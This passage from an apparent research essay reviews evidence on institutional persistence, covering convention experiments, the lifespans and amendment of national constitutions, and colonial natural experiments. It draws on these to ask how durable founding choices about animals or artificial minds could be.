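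So in a group of 20, five determined latecomers could undo what the founders had established. This weakens the case for acting early, but it also means that the next determined minority could undo an advocate's own success. The 25 percent figure should not be applied to politics, because members of these groups had little reason to keep the old convention except that others were using it. Real institutions often have defenders who would lose money or power if the rules changed.

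Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied populations of language models instead of people, and found that the models formed conventions and that committed minorities could overturn those conventions. Language models resemble the participants in an AI transition more closely than students do, but a coordination game leaves out the conflicts of interest that would make AI governance difficult.

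### Why some first choices held and others faded

These results differ largely because of what happens when one person departs from the established choice. In the experiments with the light, a newcomer who guessed lower lost nothing, and the next newcomer heard his lower guess, so small departures added up. In the median game, a lone deviator lost money and changed nothing, so the first outcome held. In the minimum-effort game, one cautious player was enough to make high effort unprofitable for everyone else, so others cut their effort too and it kept falling.

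Real rules differ in the same way. A driver who switches to the other side of the road endangers himself and gives other drivers no reason to follow, but a farmer who quietly ignores an animal welfare rule saves money and makes it harder for competitors to keep obeying it. Without inspectors, such a rule is closer to the minimum-effort game than to the median game, and establishing it early would do little to protect it.

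Enforcement could change that, but none of these experiments included a group with the power to punish deviators or change the payoffs in its own favour. The participants also cared little about the answer. MacNeil and Sherif acknowledged that judging a light does not involve people the way politics or religion does, and they expected attitudes on those subjects to last much longer, sometimes for generations after they had stopped being useful. For both reasons, laboratory results may understate how long founding choices last.

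The short duration of the experiments biases them in the opposite direction, toward overstating how long conventions last. Van Huyck and colleagues' groups kept their first median for about ten rounds, with the same players and payoffs throughout. Over a century, both would change. MacNeil and Sherif give an example from the United States Army, where enlisted men customarily addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). Old soldiers taught the custom to the first wartime conscripts with some success, but after a year of war only a few old-timers still used it.

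## Survival records: how long national constitutions last

National constitutions provide a much longer test of durability than any laboratory experiment can. Their drafters usually want them to last, their starting dates are known, and historians can trace the failures as well as the survivors. The political scientists Zachary Elkins and James Melton and the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg have tried to list every constitution that an independent state has adopted since 1789. Their paper *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007) counts 792 up to 2006. Governments had replaced 518 of these and suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force.

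### What counts as a new constitution

The dataset includes a document if it has a title such as "constitution" or "basic law", if it makes itself the country's highest law, or if it sets up or suspends an executive or a legislature. About 90 percent of the included documents qualify by title. The dataset excludes the United Kingdom.

A change counts as an amendment if politicians followed the existing constitution's amendment procedure, and as a replacement if they did not. The American Constitution counts as a replacement for the Articles of Confederation because the delegates in Philadelphia ignored the Articles' procedure. These categories do not always match how much the text changed. South Korea has overhauled its whole constitution by amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result new. But replacements generally change more than amendments do. Across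 92 features of the texts, the correlation between the old and new versions is 0.53 for replacements and 0.98 for amendments.

The dataset counts a constitution as ended when another replaces it or a government formally suspends it. A constitution still counts as in force if a dictator ignores it or legislators have used amendments to rewrite most of it. The dataset therefore measures how long documents stay formally in force, which may be longer than they constrain anyone.

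### Nine years or nineteen

Published figures for the typical lifespan differ by about a factor of two. According to Cambridge University Press's description of *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), the book that came out of the researchers' project, half of all constitutions last no more than nine years. A nearly identical description from the Cline Center, a research centre at the University of Illinois, gives nineteen years.

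Much of the confusion comes from constitutions still in force, because nobody knows how long they will last. Treating their present age as their final age understates their lifespans, and leaving them out discards many of the most durable. In survival analysis, researchers instead include each constitution for as long as they have observed it. For each age, they calculate what share of the constitutions known to have reached that age ended then. Multiplying the shares that survived each successive age gives the chance of a constitution lasting to any later age.

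In a hypothetical set of ten constitutions, three ended at age 4, three are still in force at age 6, two ended at 15, and two are still in force at 40. The median of these ages is 6 and the mean is 14. In survival analysis, 70 percent last past age 4. The three still in force at age 6 are then removed from the calculation without being counted as failures. Of the four known to have reached 15, two ended at that age, so the estimated share that lasts past 15 is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent. The estimated median lifespan is therefore 15 years, more than double the raw median of 6.

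The real figures show a similar gap. Elkins and colleagues' early draft of the paper (2006), which covered 736 constitutions, reported a mean of 14.9 years and a median of eight, which appear to be raw lifespans. The University of Illinois' *Well constituted constitutions* (2007) gave an average of 16 years for about 760 constitutions. The 2007 version of the paper gave a mean of 17 years, but its survival curve implies that "one-half of constitutions are likely to be dead by age 18".

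| Figure | Source | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean 14.9, median 8 | 2006 draft | Apparently raw lifespans |
| Mean 17 | 2007 paper | Probably raw lifespans |
| Median 18 | 2007 paper | Survival estimate |
| 19 | 2009 book | Model prediction |
| 9 | Publisher's description | Unclear |

The 17-year mean almost certainly does not come from the survival curve. If half of constitutions reach 18 and 19 percent reach 50, the average one should live for more than 20 years on any plausible shape of the curve, even if all the survivors ended on their fiftieth birthday. (The paper also puts the share alive at 50 at 25 percent in another passage, without explaining the difference.)

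The published median of 19 years is better supported than the published median of nine. In the book's *Conclusion*, Elkins and colleagues call 19 years the "predicted life expectancy" of constitutions since 1789, which is consistent with the earlier survival estimate of 18. The University of Texas at Austin's *Cultivating Statehood* (2013) also reports that half of all constitutions last more than 19 years. The nine may be a misprint, or it may be a raw median, since it is close to the draft's eight.

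### Regions, outliers and periods

The 2006 draft breaks down the apparently raw lifespans by region:

| Region | Median (years) | Mean (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Western Europe | 15 | 31.5 |
| Asia | 11 | 16.7 |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 10 | 10.6 |
| North America | 8 | 39.4 |
| Middle East | 7 | 16.0 |
| South America | 7 | 12.4 |
| Africa | 6 | 9.9 |

The mean lifespan of constitutions in North America is five times the median, mostly because of the United States. In other regions too, a few long-lasting constitutions pull the mean well above the median. Even in Western Europe, the median is only 15 years.

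At the other extreme, the Dominican Republic has written 29 constitutions since 1844 and Haiti has written 24, so the two countries on Hispaniola account for 7 percent of the world's total. *Book Review* (2009), a blog post about the book, suggests that the average lifespan would probably be at least a bit longer without them. Removing all 53 from the 2007 count raises the 17-year mean by only about one year.

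Constitutions written up to the First World War lasted 21 years on average, compared with 12 for those written since. The survival curve beyond a century can only be based on old constitutions. If newer ones are more fragile, the curve overstates how many of them will last that long.

The trend does not hold everywhere. Brian Christopher Jones, a law lecturer at the University of Liverpool, notes that Denmark's four pre-war constitutions lasted 26 years on average, while its 1953 constitution has lasted 72. He also compares Switzerland's pre-war average of 33.5 years with the 26 years its current constitution has lasted so far. That comparison is misleading because the current constitution is still in force and may outlast all its predecessors.

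The Comparative Constitutions Project released a sixth version of the researchers' record in 2026, covering events through 2025. Anyone could use it to re-estimate the 19-year figure with almost two more decades of data.

### How many reach a hundred

If a constitution's risk of ending were the same every year, a median lifespan of 19 years would mean that about 3.6 percent of surviving constitutions end each year. The share left after 100 years would be 0.5 raised to the power 100/19, or 2.6 percent.

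Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, found that 14 of more than 900 constitutions, or about 1.5 percent, had lasted 100 years. Two of the 14, those of Canada and New Zealand, are collections of documents, which Ginsburg and Melton treat as anomalies. The share looks lower than predicted, but most of the 900 were written too recently to have reached that age.

The share of constitutions that reach 100 should be calculated only from those written at least 100 years ago. Independent states wrote 37 constitutions between 1789 and 1814, and three of them, the American, the Swedish and the Norwegian, reached 100, which is 8 percent. Three is a small number, but a rougher count gives a similar share. In the 2006 draft, a quarter of constitutional events date from 1923 or earlier, which suggests that about 185 of its 736 constitutions were old enough to have reached 100,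 or nearly so. Fourteen did, which is also close to 8 percent and roughly three times the share expected if constitutions faced the same risk of ending every year.

The extra survivors could mean that constitutions grow stronger with age, or only that the weaker ones failed early. Suppose that four-fifths of constitutions have a half-life of 15 years, one-fifth have a half-life of 70 years, and none grow stronger with age. Half would survive for 19 years, 20 percent for 50, and 8 percent for 100. Those figures match the record well, so survival shares alone cannot show whether constitutions grow stronger with age.

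The direct estimates of hazard by age also change between versions. In the 2006 draft, the risk peaks in a constitution's early forties and again at about 140. In the 2007 paper, it peaks around ages 10 and 35, and constitutions do not start to settle until almost 50, although the researchers judged that decline was the main pattern. In the book, there is a single peak. In *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (I-CONnect, 2009), Elkins quotes a hazard of about 27 per 1,000 at age 15, falling to about 20 per 1,000 by age 50. These rates are hard to reconcile with a 19-year median, because a hazard that never exceeded 27 per 1,000 would leave more than half of constitutions in force at age 25.

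The hazard seems lower still for very old constitutions. By 2014, the 14 that reached age 100 had lasted a combined total of about 790 further years, and four had ended (not counting Argentina's, which lapsed between 1966 and 1983). That is about 5 endings per 1,000 constitution-years, or a half-life of about 140 years, though an estimate from four endings could easily be off by a factor of two. Sweden's constitution was 165 years old when it was replaced in 1974. The record gives some support to Pierson's claim that arrangements get harder to leave with time, but it doesn't show a hazard that keeps falling towards zero. Few constitutions reach 100, and the French constitution of 1791 lasted little more than a year, though its drafters had no less reason for hope than the Americans two years earlier.

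### What ends constitutions

Elkins and colleagues attribute most replacements to the ambitions of presidents and other executives. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and wrote another. A written constitution can restrain such a president only by helping citizens and rival politicians agree on what counts as a violation, so that each expects others to join in resisting it. This is the coordination account of persistence applied to constitutions, and it implies that a constitution should last longer if people know it well and regard it as legitimate.

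The researchers tested their theory by estimating hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means a factor doubles the yearly risk of replacement, other things being equal, and a ratio of 0.5 means it halves it.

| Factor | Hazard ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Coup, in the same year or the two years before | 2.21 |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 |
| Each new constitution among immediate neighbours in the past five years | 1.12 |
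| Each point of movement towards autocracy, on a 20-point scale | 1.09 |
| Each point of movement towards democracy | 1.02 (not significant) |
| A court with power to review laws | 0.57 |
| The longest text compared with the shortest | 0.26 |

Most constitutions survive even severe shocks. If a coup raises the yearly chance that a constitution ends from 3.6 percent to 8 percent for three years, about 78 percent of constitutions will still be in force afterwards. A ten-point swing towards autocracy would multiply the yearly chance by about 2.4.

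The evidence that inclusive drafting helps constitutions last is weaker than the researchers' conclusions suggest. They had no direct measure of who took part in the drafting, so they used proxies. Constitutions written while a country was becoming more democratic faced a slightly lower hazard (a ratio of 0.96 per point), but those written under foreign occupation did no worse than others. Approval by referendum or by an elected convention helped only in democracies. In the most autocratic states, it was associated with a 41 percent higher hazard, perhaps because people don't find a staged referendum convincing.

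The finding about detail surprised the researchers, who had expected long constitutions to be too rigid. Ginsburg and Melton suggest that a detailed text shows the parties trusted each other enough to agree on specifics. A detailed text can also include promises to powerful groups, which then have a reason to defend the whole document. A founder who wanted to protect animals could likewise give an influential group a stake in the constitution that contains those protections.

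These estimates changed a lot between versions of the study. In the 2006 draft, neither public approval nor length had a clear effect, and judicial review was associated with nearly three times the hazard, compared with about half in the 2007 version. The researchers suspected that the 2006 result for judicial review arose because the practice had become popular in a period when constitutions were short-lived, and the 2007 model allowed for differences between periods. Ease of amendment was the only design feature that clearly lowered the risk in both versions. Even the improved 2007 model compares countries that differ in many other ways, including how well their rival groups already cooperate.

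New constitutions also tend to follow shifts in power. In the 2006 draft, the chance of a new constitution was 29 percent in the three years after a large move towards democracy and 20 percent in the three years before. For large moves towards autocracy, it was 25 percent after and 13 percent before. Many constitutions therefore record the outcome of a power struggle that was already settled, and a constitution may last more because the winners were strong than because of what the drafters chose.

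### Jefferson, Madison and the right to bind later generations

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, quoted in *Measuring and Manipulating Constitutional Evaluations in the States*, Thomas Jefferson wrote that "the earth belongs always to the living generation". He held that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right". He used mortality tables to estimate that a majority of the adults alive at any moment would be dead after 19 years.

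Jefferson's figure matches the estimate by Elkins and colleagues only by coincidence, though they call him "uncannily prescient." He was calculating when a constitution loses its authority, whereas most constitutions end because of coups, wars and ambitious presidents, at ages from one year to 165.

Madison, who had just helped get the new American Constitution ratified, saw more merit in longevity, as Elkins and colleagues recount in the *Introduction* to their book. They mostly agree with him, arguing that courts, parties and central banks need time to develop around a set of rules, and that citizens need time to learn what the rules forbid. They also find that countries with durable constitutions tend to have stable democracy and more foreign investment, but acknowledge that they cannot tell which causes which.

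Anyone who hopes to settle the treatment of animals or artificial minds for centuries has to answer Jefferson's objection that later generations would live under rules they never chose. One possible reply is that his principle protects only people who can rewrite the rules when they expire. Animals can't, so letting protections expire every 19 years would give them no more say than keeping the protections in force. But this reply assumes that the founders' protections are good, and a founding generation that was wrong about animals would bind its successors just as firmly.

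## Constitutions that survive by being amended

Most constitutions allow amendments, so later generations can change a constitution without replacing it. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had their constitutions amended so that they could stay in office longer. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela wanted the same thing, but opponents in the legislature stood in the way of an amendment, so the two presidents replaced their countries' constitutions, in 1993 and 1999 respectively.

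Elkins and colleagues use these cases to explain why constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer. In *Replacing and Amending Constitutions*, Negretto similarly argues that Latin American politicians since 1978 have been likely to replace a constitution when they could not adapt it through amendments or court rulings. Three of the five documents survived, but none kept its original limit on the president. The ease of change that keeps a constitution in force also lets later politicians remove what its founders put in it, a problem known as the flexibility paradox.

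### How much easy amendment helps

The number of amendments is a poor measure of how easy amendments are to pass, because the same crisis can produce both amendments and a new constitution. Elkins and colleagues therefore modelled the chance that a country would amend its constitution in a given year, based on its political conditions and its amendment procedure, including how many bodies must agree and by how large a majority. They then set the political conditions to their average values and used the resulting chance to score ease of amendment.

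A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13 percent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. If a constitution's risk of ending were the same every year, these chances would imply half-lives of about 97 and 17 years.

Part of this gap may come from the researchers' rule that any change made under the existing procedure counts as an amendment, even if it replaces the whole text. Under this rule, a constitution that is completely rewritten counts as dead only if the government broke the procedure to do it, which is more likely to be necessary where the procedure is hard.

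The estimate also cannot show whether very easy amendment shortens a constitution's life, because the model assumes that each step towards easier amendment cuts the hazard by the same proportion. In their 2009 book, the researchers warn against too much flexibility because, as the legal scholar Friedman explains in *The Endurance of State Constitutions*, a completely flexible constitution no longer sets stable limits on ordinary politics. That argument concerns the purpose of constitutions rather than their lifespan, since a document that any majority could rewrite might last forever by the dataset's definition.

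### Rules or habits

Ginsburg and Melton later doubted that the formal rule matters so much. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) reports that a country's "amendment culture" predicts constitutional change better than its amendment rule does. They define amendment culture as shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, whatever the amendment's subject, and measure it by how often the country amended its previous constitution. In their data, requirements for larger majorities were even associated with more amendments.

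*The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016), a review essay by the legal scholars Contiades and Fotiadou, gives examples of how a rule's effect depends on context. Britain has no formal barrier to constitutional change, but politicians' self-restraint limits it. Greece requires a general election between the two parliamentary stages of a revision, to give voters a say. Greeks normally vote on other issues, so the election mainly delays the revision.

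The measure of culture may also capture the effect of the amendment rule. Countries often copy their old rule into a new constitution, so the rule may explain a low amendment rate under both. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that American amendment culture looks "fossilized" on this measure, because nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation. But amending the Articles required the consent of all thirteen states, which could by itself explain why no amendment passed.

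Amendment rules are not the whole explanation, though. The same article describes a ranking in which the German and Japanese constitutions tied as among the hardest to amend. Yet Germany has amended its Basic Law more than 60 times since 1949, while Japan did not amend its constitution once in 75 years. A founder who writes an easy amendment clause therefore can't count on the 70 percent survival rate, which is probably due in part to politicians in some countries already preferring to amend a constitution rather than replace it.

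### Norway, the United States and Japan

Norwegian scholars have counted 316 amendments to their country's constitution, made in 67 different years since 1814. One parliament proposes a change, and after an election a later one must pass it by a two-thirds majority. Only property holders and civil servants could vote at first, but by 1913 amendments had extended the vote to all Norwegians over 25. Other amendments admitted Jews to the country in 1851 and Jesuits in 1956. An amendment in 2012 ended the rule that half the members of the Council of State, the king's cabinet, must be Lutheran.

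The drafters of Norway's constitution would recognise the elected parliament and the hereditary monarchy, but would be surprised that ministers answer to parliament rather than the king. On the similarity index that Ginsburg and Melton use, the Norwegian text as it stood in 2004 is closer to constitutions from the 1990s and 2000s than to the American, Dutch and Belgian constitutions of its own era.

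Norway's constitution needed more than flexibility to survive. King Oscar II vetoed the change to ministers' responsibilities three times, and gave way only after parliament had impeached his ministers. In 1940 King Haakon VII refused a German demand to recognise Vidkun Quisling's puppet government. In a paper that Norway's foreign ministry funded for the bicentenary, Ginsburg and Melton accept that the constitution might have ended if either king had chosen differently.

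Members of Congress have proposed more than 12,000 amendments to the American Constitution, and the states have ratified 27. Judges have done much of the updating instead, although the text does not expressly give them the power to review laws. In the 1930s, the Supreme Court accepted much wider federal control of the economy without any amendment. *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* notes that many scholars think new constitutional rules emerge this way, and that some of these rules conflict sharply with earlier understandings.

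The delegates who met in Philadelphia would recognise the presidency, the two chambers of Congress and the states' equal votes in the Senate, but probably not the reach of the federal government. Ginsburg and Melton compare the US Constitution to Jeanne Calment, who smoked until she was 117 and lived to 122. They mean that its long survival is no reason for other countries to copy it, and they think most countries lack courts that could do what the American ones have done.

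Japan's constitution, which American occupation officials largely drafted, took effect in 1947 and has never been amended. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses and a majority in a referendum. But its most famous clause, Article 9, no longer means what it seems to say. The article renounces war and says that Japan will not maintain armed forces, yet Japan has had its Self-Defense Forces since 1954, and in 2014 the cabinet reinterpreted the article to let them help defend an ally under attack.

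### American state constitutions

The American states are a second sample, and they have more national history in common than the cases in the first. Their constitutions are much easier to change than the federal one. Three-quarters of the nearly 5,000 state amendments proposed between 1980 and 2018 passed.

New Hampshire's first constitution, from 1776, was a wartime stopgap with no amendment procedure, and the state replaced it after eight years. The second, which voters in town meetings accepted after rejecting several drafts, is still in force. It required a new convention every seven years. The first such convention, in 1791, revised it so thoroughly that voters declined to call another for decades. In the 1960s they made amendment easier by letting the legislature propose changes.

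This fits the pattern among national constitutions, but Michigan doesn't. More detailed national constitutions tend to last longer, and Michigan's constitution is much more detailed than New Hampshire's, with 34 provisions on local government alone. Yet Michigan has had four constitutions since 1835. Elkins and colleagues themselves cite a study of American states by Berkowitz and Clay, which found that shorter constitutions lasted longer. Friedman suggests that New Hampshire's general principles have lasted because its courts were willing to interpret them, though he calls his comparison anecdotal. Whether detail helps a constitution last therefore seems to depend on the setting, so a founder should not rely on detail for durability.

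### What a replacement keeps

A founder's choices can also outlast the constitution itself. New constitutions have a 0.53 correlation with the ones they replace, which means drafters keep much of the old content. Some of that similarity would exist anyway, because constitutions everywhere cover many of the same subjects.

Repeated amendment can remove more of a constitution's original text than a single replacement does. If the text's correlation with its previous version were 0.98 in every year with amendments, the researchers' figure, and each change were independent of earlier ones, the correlation with the original would be multiplied by 0.98 in each such year. It would fall to 0.53 after 31 of these years, the same as for a replacement, and to about 0.26 after Norway's 67. This estimate is rough, because amendments vary in size and some reverse earlier ones, but it shows how a constitution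 that has never ended could preserve less of its founders' text than one that has been replaced once. Advocates who care about one provision would learn more from records of how long provisions last than from how long whole documents survive.

### Whether anyone follows the text

Even a provision that survives may have no effect, or take effect only decades later. The legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg use the term "sham constitutions" for those whose promises the government does not keep. Mexico's 1917 constitution was among the most progressive of its time, but Elkins and colleagues say that it did not match the country's politics until the 1940s and brought no real political competition until the 1990s.

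A government can also protect rights that its constitution doesn't list. Norway's 1814 text contained 14 of the 116 rights that Ginsburg and Melton track, compared with an average of 10 at the time and more than 50 today. In 2014 Norway still ranked low on their count, but it scored at the top of every index of how well governments protect human rights in practice. It had protected many newer rights through ordinary law, treaties and custom. The number of rights in a constitution is therefore a poor guide to how a government treats people.

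On the coordination account, a written right matters if it helps people act together against a government that breaks it. Rights that belong to organised groups should then be harder to ignore than rights that individuals have to defend alone, because a church or a trade union already has members, money and lawyers, which a prisoner facing torture usually lacks. Adam Chilton and Versteeg draw a similar distinction between rights exercised by organisations and rights exercised by individuals. A clause protecting animals would be even easier to ignore unless it also gave some organisation the standing to enforce it.

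### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some founders try to escape the paradox by forbidding later generations to amend certain clauses. The legal scholar Richard Albert's earliest example, in The Sun's interview *Made to Be Broken*, is the constitution John Locke wrote for Carolina in 1669. Locke meant the whole document to be unamendable, but it did not last. Ecuador's 1861 constitution barred amendments to its articles on religion, representative government and the separation of powers, and the country replaced it eight years later. Tunisia's 2014 constitution also protected several provisions from amendment, and President Kais Saied replaced it in 2022.

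When a constitution bans amendments to a clause, people who want to change it can still discard the whole constitution. The ban may encourage them to, since it leaves them no lawful way to get what they want. These are only a few cases, however, and a proper test would compare every constitution that has unamendable clauses with similar ones that don't.

Since 1814, Norway's constitution has forbidden amendments that contradict its principles or alter its "spirit". The ban has lasted, perhaps because it is vague, and Norway has passed all 316 of its amendments under it. Germany's Basic Law later revived the idea. Founders can also use such clauses to protect themselves, as in Fiji's 2013 constitution, which gave special protection to its immunity provisions.

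Until 1808, the American Constitution barred any amendment that would let Congress stop the import of slaves. The ban held for its full term, and Congress outlawed the trade from the first day it could. In 1861 Congress passed an amendment that would have permanently barred later amendments from giving it the power to abolish slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. The Constitution still forbids any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. But Albert argues in *America's Amoral Constitution* that no rule in the document is truly unamendable.

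### The American founders as a test

The record so far gives mixed support to MacAskill's suggestion, in his Forethought essay, that some of the American founders' values may last for an extremely long time. Elections at fixed intervals, the separation of powers and freedom of religion have lasted for more than two centuries, but the founders' protection of slavery has not. The Constitution counted three-fifths of a state's slaves when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, which gave slaveholders extra power, and it required the return of people who escaped to free states.

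The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, 76 years after the Constitution took effect. Because abolition followed the amendment procedure, records of constitutional survival show no break that year, but the procedure alone could not have produced it. In 1860, 15 of the 33 states allowed slavery, and any nine could have blocked an amendment, so the rigidity that protected the founders' better choices also protected slavery, their worst choice. Abolition came through a war that killed more than 600,000 people.

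The lasting part also may not have depended much on the Philadelphia delegates. Before they met, Massachusetts had adopted a constitution with a bill of rights and separated powers in 1780, and New Hampshire had drawn heavily on it for its own constitution of 1784, as Friedman describes. Many Americans would probably have lived under similar rules without the federal Constitution, although a loose group of states might not have spread those rules across a continent.

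Whether the founders' values survived also depends on how broadly one describes them. Government by consent survived, but most states in 1789 practised something closer to government by the consent of white men with property, which has since been abandoned. MacAskill's phrase "modified but recognisable" allows for the broad description. Anyone who wants to protect animals or artificial minds needs the narrow one, because they care most about who counts, and later Americans overturned the founders' answer to that question.

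MacAskill imagines checking an AI that enforces a constitution against a stored copy of its original self, which he likens to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret their own text. The American founders' principles lasted without such a check. Later judges and legislators could not consult Madison, and they kept much of his wording while changing what it meant and whom it covered.

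## Natural experiments: the long effects of colonial institutions

Norway's constitution of 1814 is still in force, but an institution can also have effects long after it ends. Spain abolished the mita, a system of forced labour in the Andes, in 1812, yet the districts that supplied the labour are still poorer than their neighbours. Records of how long constitutions last don't include such effects, because they cover only the period when a constitution is in force.

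Economists use natural experiments, which are comparisons based on historical accidents, to look for surviving effects. Colonial history offers many, because European governments imposed different rules on neighbouring populations, often for reasons that had little to do with the places themselves.

### Settler mortality as an instrument

Countries with secure property rights tend to be rich, but this doesn't show that the rights made them rich. Rich countries can afford better courts, and something else, such as climate, could cause both the wealth and the secure rights. Economists can get around this problem with an instrumental variable, which here is a factor that affects income only by changing institutions. If income varies with that factor, institutions must affect income.

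In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson compared former colonies using the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops there between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. They argue that where Europeans could expect to survive, many settled and insisted on property rights and limits on government. Where Europeans died in large numbers, the colonial power was more likely to build a state for extracting resources, as King Leopold did in the Congo. If those institutions outlived colonial rule, old death rates should predict how well governments protect property today, and therefore how high incomes are.

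The sample has 64 former colonies. An index from 0 to 10 measures their institutions by how safe investments were from government seizure between 1985 and 1995. The published estimates imply that a colony where settlers died at ten times the rate of another scores 1.4 points lower on the index and had about 73 percent less income in 1995, a difference of 1.32 in natural logs. Dividing 1.32 by 1.4 gives an estimated effect of 0.94 on log income per index point (standard error 0.16), so one extra point multiplies income by about 2.6. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that raising Nigeria's score of 5.6 to Chile's 7.8 could eventually increase Nigeria's income as much as sevenfold. Chile's actual income was more than 11 times Nigeria's.

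The division is valid only if settler mortality affects present income through institutions alone, an assumption that economists call the exclusion restriction. The assumption would fail if the diseases that killed settlers still hold economies back. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that malaria and yellow fever mostly killed adults who had not grown up with them. In Bengal and Madras, British troops died at rates of 70 to 170 per 1,000 a year, while local troops in the same army died at rates of 11 and 13, slightly below the rate for British troops in Britain. Controlling for malaria in 1994 lowers the estimated effect of institutions on income from 0.94 to 0.69. They think 0.69 is too low because badly governed countries are also worse at getting rid of malaria.

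The study also gives some direct evidence of how well institutions persisted. The limits on a country's executive in 1900 account for 20 percent of the variation in the property index almost a century later, so most of the variation comes from something else (or from errors in the measures). The average limits on the executive, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Settler mortality | 1900 | 1990 |
| --- | --- | --- |
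| Lowest quarter of colonies | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Second quarter | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Third quarter | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Highest quarter | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The four groups keep their order, so relative persistence is perfect at this level of detail, but absolute persistence is poor because the limits became stronger in every group. Part of that rise is an artefact, because countries that were still colonies in 1900 automatically received the lowest score.

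Institutions that persisted usually had defenders. Most Latin American countries kept Spain's monopolies and trade regulations for much of the nineteenth century, and Guatemala had forced labour until it became a democracy in 1945. New rulers who inherit an extractive state can use it at once, whereas courts and limits on power are hard to build. A small ruling group has more reason to keep such a state, because each member gets a larger share of what it extracts.

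### The dispute over the death rates

David Albouy's 2012 comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* questions the quality of its mortality data. He found that 36 of the 64 countries have death rates taken from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. The data also mix labourers, bishops and soldiers, with many of the soldiers on campaign, in a way that he says favours the paper's hypothesis. An army on campaign usually loses more men to disease than a garrison does, so using campaign figures for one colony and garrison figures for another could create a difference in death rates that settlers would not have faced.

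When Albouy allowed for these problems, the link between mortality and property rights was no longer robust. This objection is serious because the method divides by the size of that link. If a tenfold rise in mortality lowered the index by 0.14 points instead of 1.4, the same income gap would imply that property rights had ten times as large an effect on income, and as the link approaches zero, the estimate becomes meaningless.

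Acemoglu and colleagues (2012) reply that Albouy discards all the data from Latin America and much of it from Africa, almost 60 percent of the sample, despite plenty of information on how many Europeans died there. They add that he marks campaigns inconsistently, and that even modest corrections undermine his claims. In an earlier version of the reply, *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (2011), they accept that a few colonies have extreme death rates but report that limiting the influence of these outliers strengthens their results.

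Auer (2007), in another paper titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, tried to avoid the disputed records by predicting mortality from a geographic model of disease. That reopens the question of whether geography affects income in other ways. In October 2024, when Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the Nobel prize in economics, the blog post *Controversy over recently honored claims in the paper* (2024) passed on an economist's report that many colleagues still doubted the data, the strength of the instrument and the choice of sample. The blogger, who had not studied the case, added that such doubts mean the data also fit other theories, not that the theory is wrong.

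Results in the original paper give reason not to rely on the exact figure. Without the African countries the estimate falls to 0.58, and without the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand it rises to 1.28. One index point therefore multiplies income by 1.8 in the first sample and by 3.6 in the second. Among African countries alone, the effect on the main measure is not statistically significant. Colonial institutions plausibly still affect income, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

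### Prosperity that did not persist

*Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) reports that among countries colonised by Europeans in the past 500 years, those that were relatively rich in 1500 are now relatively poor. Nobody recorded national incomes in 1500, so the paper uses urbanisation and population density as substitutes. It explains the reversal by arguing that Europeans were more likely to introduce investment-friendly institutions in places that had been poor. Prosperous regions had dense populations that Europeans could tax and put to work, while emptier regions had room for settlers.

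If this is right, colonial institutions lasted, but they also ended an older pattern in which rich societies stayed rich. A historian who studied these societies up to 1490 might have concluded that early leads last. Outsiders then ended those leads, and any slow decay that the historian could have measured had little to do with it. Similarly, a new technology in Arthur's model can overcome an incumbent's head start if it is good enough.

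The reversal is disputed. *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) reports that a measure of urbanisation with more observations gives a positive but not significant correlation between income then and now. It also criticises the population density figures for not measuring people per unit of arable land. If these criticisms are right, the evidence for a break around 1500 is weaker. That would not strengthen the case that founders have lasting influence, since a country's wealth could persist because of its soil or location.

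The African slave trades may have caused a similar reversal. In *The Long-term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008), Nunn used shipping records and documents that listed slaves' ethnicities to estimate how many people each country lost. Countries that lost more people are poorer today. In 2000, average income was $1,834 in African countries and $8,809 in the rest of the world (Nunn, *Understanding the Long-Run Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, 2017).

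Nunn found that the most developed parts of Africa tended to export the most slaves, so initial differences in development should have hidden the effect of the exports on later income instead of creating it. He then used sailing distances as instruments for slave exports, and the estimates again suggested that larger exports caused worse economic performance. This method assumes that the distances affected income only through slave exports, which is doubtful if they also influenced ordinary trade. Nunn and Wantchekon later proposed that lost trust explains part of the effect.

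### Two forced-labour systems with opposite legacies

From 1573, the Spanish government in Peru and Bolivia made communities inside a designated area send a seventh of their adult men to the mines each year. Communities outside the area were exempt. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) uses regression discontinuity to compare places on either side of the boundary.

Researchers using this method look for a sudden jump in living standards at an old administrative boundary. Altitude and rainfall usually change little over a short distance, so they are unlikely to cause such a jump. Suppose average consumption rises steadily towards the boundary, reaching 80 just inside it, but is 100 just outside. The researcher ignores the steady rise and attributes the jump of 20 to whatever changes at the boundary. The conclusion fails if the boundary followed an older difference between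 the two sides, or if some other rule also changed there.

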